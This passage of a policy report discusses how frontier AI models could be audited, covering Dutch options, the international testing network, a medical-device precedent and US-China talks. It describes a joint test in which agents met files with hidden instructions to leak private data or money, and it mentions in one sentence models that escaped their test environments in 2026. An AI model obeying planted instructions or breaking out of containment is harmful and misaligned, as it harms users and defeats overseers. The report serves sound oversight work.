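In 2027, the Netherlands will chair the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has 46 member countries. The Council produced a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Dutch government describes as the first legally binding international agreement of its kind. The government plans to use the presidency to get as many countries as possible to join the treaty.

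The treaty requires countries to protect people against the risks of AI. The Netherlands was among the first to try HUDERIA, the Council's method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. As chair, the Netherlands could propose guidance on applying the method to frontier models before release. This might be useful for examining discrimination or manipulation, but it would be less suited to finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, which are not members of the Council, though the treaty is open to non-members.

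The Netherlands will have more influence over EU legislation when it holds the EU presidency in 2029. For six months, Dutch ministers will chair most meetings of their European colleagues and broker compromises between them. They can't propose laws, so the Commission would have to propose an amendment requiring audits, preferably before the presidency starts. The Netherlands would need to begin persuading the Commission in 2027 or 2028. The Dutch government instead plans to use the years before the presidency to strengthen the EU's external policy and communication on AI.

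Even a successful presidency would not lead to compulsory audits soon. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models two years after the Act entered into force. If governments agreed on an audit requirement in 2029 and allowed the same interval, the first compulsory audit would take place in about 2031. The presidency is a reason to start working on a proposal now, but it can't do much about models released before then.

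### What the Netherlands could do by itself

In its December 2025 reply, the Dutch government said that it would pool the central government's purchasing power to become less dependent on a few suppliers. It already sets conditions on the origin of training data when it buys generative AI. It could also require suppliers to provide an independent report on the underlying model that states who paid for the report and what the examiner could see.

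No developer would commission an audit just to sell to Dutch ministries. But a company that already had a report would have a reason to hand it over, and a stronger one if other governments used the same clause. European procurement law would require the Netherlands to apply the condition to European suppliers too. Governments usually buy a model after its release, so the clause would reward developers for an earlier audit but could not delay the release.

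A Dutch safety institute could examine AI models itself, which no existing body is equipped to do. In the 2024 Tweede Kamer exchange, the State Secretary explained that the government's AI validation team builds testing tools and advises policymakers, but can't make developers disclose anything. The Dutch Data Protection Authority can require disclosure, but only where a system processes personal data.

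Finding qualified staff would be harder than paying for audits, and getting access to models would be harder still. The government has awarded €13.5 million for the development of GPT-NL, an open Dutch language model. Even at one dollar to the euro, that sum would pay for between 22 and 45 audits at the lowest assurance level, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Developers already give the British and American institutes access to their models, but have no obligation to give a Dutch institute access.

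The institute would therefore have to offer something the others lack. One possibility is cybersecurity, where the Dutch government believes the country has an international reputation and good intelligence. It could also supply the independent experts whom the European Commission can appoint to examine a model. A publicly funded Dutch institute that did no work for developers would easily pass the Commission's check on experts' past contracts.

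This would let a small country's specialists examine models that their own government couldn't demand access to. They would get that access only when the Commission decided to evaluate a model, which might be after its launch. Before it decides whether to found an institute, the Netherlands could start training such specialists, for example by paying for them to work at the Commission's AI Office.

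## How audits could work across borders

A specialist whom the European Commission appoints to examine a model reports to one authority about one market, while the developer may be selling the same model on several continents. The argument for international audits has four premises:

- Developers release their models worldwide.
- Few governments can test them.
- Separate tests of the same model waste scarce expertise.
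- Common findings give developers less reason to release a model where the rules are weakest.

### How well the premises hold

Anyone in the world can download published weights, but access to hosted models and the way they are moderated can vary. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in mainland China, and the maker of Grok told GAO that its moderation varies by user. A finding about what the weights can do therefore holds everywhere, while a finding about safeguards may hold only where the auditor tested them.

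Testing capacity is scarce, since most countries have no AI testing institute. In a 2025 exercise by an international network of these institutes, only three of the nine participating members ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The members had divided up the work, so some of the others may also have been able to run them.

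Duplicate audits waste skilled people's time more than they waste money. If ten governments each paid for an audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level, they would together spend $3 million to $6 million per model, a small sum for this industry. However, the developer's engineers would have to set up access ten times, and ten audit teams would compete for the same few virologists.

Some duplication is also useful. OpenAI's and AISI's tests ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders, so a government with only one set of results would have been misled. If two teams work independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of catching a serious problem, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one will catch it. The benefit is smaller if the teams use the same tasks, because they will tend to miss the same problems. Governments would do best to divide the risks among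 themselves, then have a second team check the most serious ones with its own methods.

Shared audit findings would do little about weak rules. A developer that launches in the United States to avoid a European requirement is responding to the law, which shared findings don't change. The findings matter only where someone can act on them. The European Commission could order a dangerous model off the market, while the British government could only object. Sharing could even make matters worse if every country had to accept every other country's audits, because developers would look for the most lenient auditor.

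### What governments and companies promised

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the Netherlands, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The EU and ten countries also backed a plan with leading developers to test new models before and after release, but China and the Netherlands did not. The plan was voluntary and did not specify what would happen if a model did badly. Developers have since given early access mainly to the British and American institutes.

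In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Several published frameworks, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

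Governments lost interest in joint declarations even sooner. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the UK and the United States refused to sign an international agreement on AI. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, treats the UK's refusal as a withdrawal from international consensus-building. The UK has remained active in technical cooperation, though, which commits it to much less.

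### The network of testing institutes

That cooperation takes place mainly in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. China is not a member, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU.

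The members dropped "safety" from the network's name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the network's long-term priorities and that the UK has become its coordinator. In July 2026 the network issued guidance on method, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers topics such as defining an evaluation's objectives.

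The United States belongs to the network but now takes part less regularly in its tests. It led the first pilot in 2024 with the UK and Singapore (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*), but it is not listed as a participant in either of the next two exercises. However, its testing centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote that the preliminary consensus from that meeting reflected much of the centre's own work. NIST added that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

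### One joint test

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the network's largest up to then. It covered AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led a study of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led a study of hacking. Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, France, Kenya and the European Commission also took part.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's study, in which two models used simulated tools to carry out three types of task. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. The rest contained a trap, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password. Two other models judged what the first two had done,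 and people who spoke the language checked the judgements.

The dataset had about 1,500 tasks, but most were translations. The sources that Seah and colleagues list add up to 158 distinct tasks, which the participants translated from English into eight other languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili.

The agents passed about 40 per cent of the tasks in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best pass rates reached about 99 per cent, though the models and topics were different.

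Agents failed a task if they did harm, but also if they refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, couldn't operate the tools. A pass rate of 40 per cent therefore doesn't mean that they did harm in the other 60 per cent. For one model tested on 158 tasks in one language, that rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

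The judging models disagreed with the human checkers on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient. If all the disagreements at the lower rate had been in favour of the tested model, a true pass rate of 40 per cent would have appeared to be 63 per cent. Two governments could therefore reach very different findings about the same model if one used judging models to save money on human checkers.

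In the hacking study, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on public benchmarks and varied the settings. Most changes made little difference, which is encouraging for institutes that want to rely on each other's results. But one model did worse as the testers raised its temperature, which makes answers more random. The models also ran into faults in the testers' virtual machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so those faults may have caused some of the low scores.

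Doubling the limit on how much text the agents could process produced almost no extra successes. The institutes warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and AISI's later results at Zero Energy, where time was the deciding factor, support this warning. Common methods need frequent revision so that old mistakes don't become standard practice.

The institutes ran the exercise to learn how to test agents, and they kept the models anonymous. The findings therefore can't be matched to any product on the market, and a hospital deciding whether to trust a particular agent would need other evidence.

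### From shared methods to an international auditor

Suppose institutes in London and Tokyo both want to audit a new American model. With shared methods, they follow the same procedure, but each runs its own test and draws its own conclusion. In a joint test, they divide the work and analyse the data together. Under recognition, Tokyo accepts London's audit in place of its own, then applies Japanese law to the result. An international auditor would be a separate body that several states set up to examine the model for all of them.

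The network's members share methods and run joint tests. No public agreement requires one government to accept another's audit of a frontier model, and no international auditor exists.

The usual model for an international auditor is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works under agreements with the states it inspects. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An international auditor that the United States refused to admit would have few frontier developers to audit, so it is more realistic for countries to recognize each other's audits.

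### A precedent from medical devices

Makers of medical devices used to receive separate inspections from each country where they sold their products. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, fully in operation since 2017, one audit can serve the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The auditor checks the manufacturer's quality system, which is its procedures for designing products, making them and handling complaints. A full audit takes place every three years, with a shorter one in each year between.

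The regulators don't have to agree on every requirement. The auditor checks the company against a common international standard, ISO 13485, and the additional requirements of each country where it sells. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the regulators are told within days, and each decides how to respond. Canada requires the audit certificate for most devices. The United States accepts the audit report in place of a routine inspection but can still send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem.

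| Condition | Medical devices | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common criteria | An international standard plus national additions | Shared advice on methods, but no agreed pass mark |
| Supervised auditors | The regulators assess the audit firms and watch some of them at work | No common accreditation |
| Exchange of reports | All five regulators can see them | Partial, and subject to secrecy and developers' terms |
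| Legal effect | Canada requires the audit; the others use it in their own ways | Binding duties in the EU, voluntary testing in the UK and at US federal level |
| A subject that changes slowly | Yes, the company's procedures | Yes for procedures, no for models |

Of these conditions, AI fully meets only the last, and only for audits of companies. That limit matters because the medical programme doesn't decide whether a device may go on sale. A maker of heart valves still needs each country's permission for the valve itself. For AI, the precedent supports recognising another country's audit of how a developer protects its weights, reports incidents and signs off releases. It offers much less support for relying on one country's test of a new model to decide whether the model may be released everywhere.

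This sort of company audit could start with the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The European Commission could use the same report when it checks compliance with the AI Act, and ask for more evidence where EU law requires it. The UK's institute could read the report before deciding what to test, and each body could still make its own judgement.

In the medical programme, the manufacturer chooses and pays its auditor, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. Supervision by five regulators reduces the danger, but AI has no equivalent supervision yet. Governments would be wise to appoint the auditors themselves, at least at first.

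### Secrets, access and criteria

The American benchmark for covered frontier models is classified. The US government could tell an ally that a model had scored below the threshold, but the ally could not check what the test had measured. Close intelligence partners could send officials with security clearance to inspect the test, but Kenya probably could not. Governments could instead recognise only the unclassified tests and treat secret ones as national additions, much as the medical regulators add their own requirements.

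Institutes also have unequal access to models. The two models in the 2025 hacking study were open-source, so every participant could run them. For a joint test of a closed model before release, the developer would have to agree to give every institute access, or a law would have to require it. The Commission can demand a model's weights, but this doesn't entitle its partners to see them.

Developers can fairly object that wide access raises the risk of a leak. If each of ten institutes had a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. To limit this risk, one or two institutes could run the sensitive tests on the developer's own servers while the others reviewed the design and the edited transcripts. Many members of the network worked this way in the hacking study, analysing transcripts of tests they had not run.

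No technical arrangement will settle disagreements about audit criteria. China's filing system mostly tests content, for example, while the UK's institute tests safety. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and then roll them out to the world, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Other governments may well want good American test methods without American values.

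Governments that disagree about criteria can still share measurements. Suppose an institute makes 500 attempts to get forbidden help from a model and succeeds twice. The failure rate is 0.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 1.4 per cent. A country that tolerates 5 per cent could accept this result, while one that tolerates only 1 per cent would ask for more attempts because the interval extends above its limit. Both could use the same report if it included the raw counts and test conditions, but the stricter country could not use one that gave only a "pass".

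Participants in a 2025 session on AI testing agreed that methods need better international collaboration, according to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The harder step is for a government to state in advance which foreign evidence it would accept and what it would do if that evidence were bad.

### The United States and China

An international scheme without China would leave out several of the developers that worry Washington most. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. They did not fully agree on terminology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had adopted the term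 "super intelligence", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

Before the US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But neither government has offered to let the other examine its companies' models.

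After the talks, Bessent highlighted an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that none of the written statements after the talks included this agreement. Trump also spoke in favour of minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Auditors would need those definitions to test a model against the safeguards.

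The US-China AI incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents at home, and then the two governments would have to agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement, only state laws.

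The channel would still be useful for audits. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government would want to know whether someone had ordered the attack. Records that an independent auditor had already examined would be more convincing than assurances over the phone.

The United States and China are forming separate groups. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026). On 15 November, the US State Department announced a declaration on secure AI supply chains with nine partners, five of which also belong to the testing network. The next day, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

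Rivalry also limits what the two sides can safely share. Detailed hacking tests and successful jailbreaks could help an attacker, but procedures for containing a model during a test, keeping logs and stopping an experiment are much safer to share. These procedures would also have been useful to the American companies whose models escaped their test environments in 2026.

Verifying the other side's claims would require an audit at AAL-4, which isn't feasible yet. At the ITU session, the non-profit Atlas Computing presented one possible component, a security mechanism on AI chips that would enforce rules several governments had agreed on. The mechanism was still a research concept. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Until that changes, each country will test its own developers' models, and the other will have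 to decide how much of the result to believe.

### Five governments compared

A developer that wanted to launch the same model in all five places at once would face the arrangements below. A favorable result in one place would not be enough for the others, partly because only the EU and China attach legal consequences to their requirements for the model or service itself.

| | Examiner | Timing | Legal force | Publication | Power to stop a release |
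| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Federal agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models count | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Voluntary at federal level; some states require disclosure, and Illinois an annual company audit from 2028 | The federal framework is secret; California requires a summary from the developer | None in the testing order; the government may use export controls or other powers |
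| European Union | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it has signed the Code; the Commission if it chooses | Before release for the developer; when it has grounds for the Commission | Binding law; the Code is voluntary | Developers report to the AI Office; outside evaluators may publish after release | Yes, the Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases, or restrict or recall it |
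| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute | Often before release | Voluntary | Selected results | None |
| China | The provider or a firm it hires; officials handle the filing | Before a public launch | Binding law, mainly about content | A public list of filed services | Yes, a service that must file cannot lawfully launch without doing so |
| Netherlands | No national examiner of frontier models | No national test; its 2024 position favours audits before release | EU law applies; the 2024 position binds nobody | No national results | None of its own for these models; the Commission acts under EU law |
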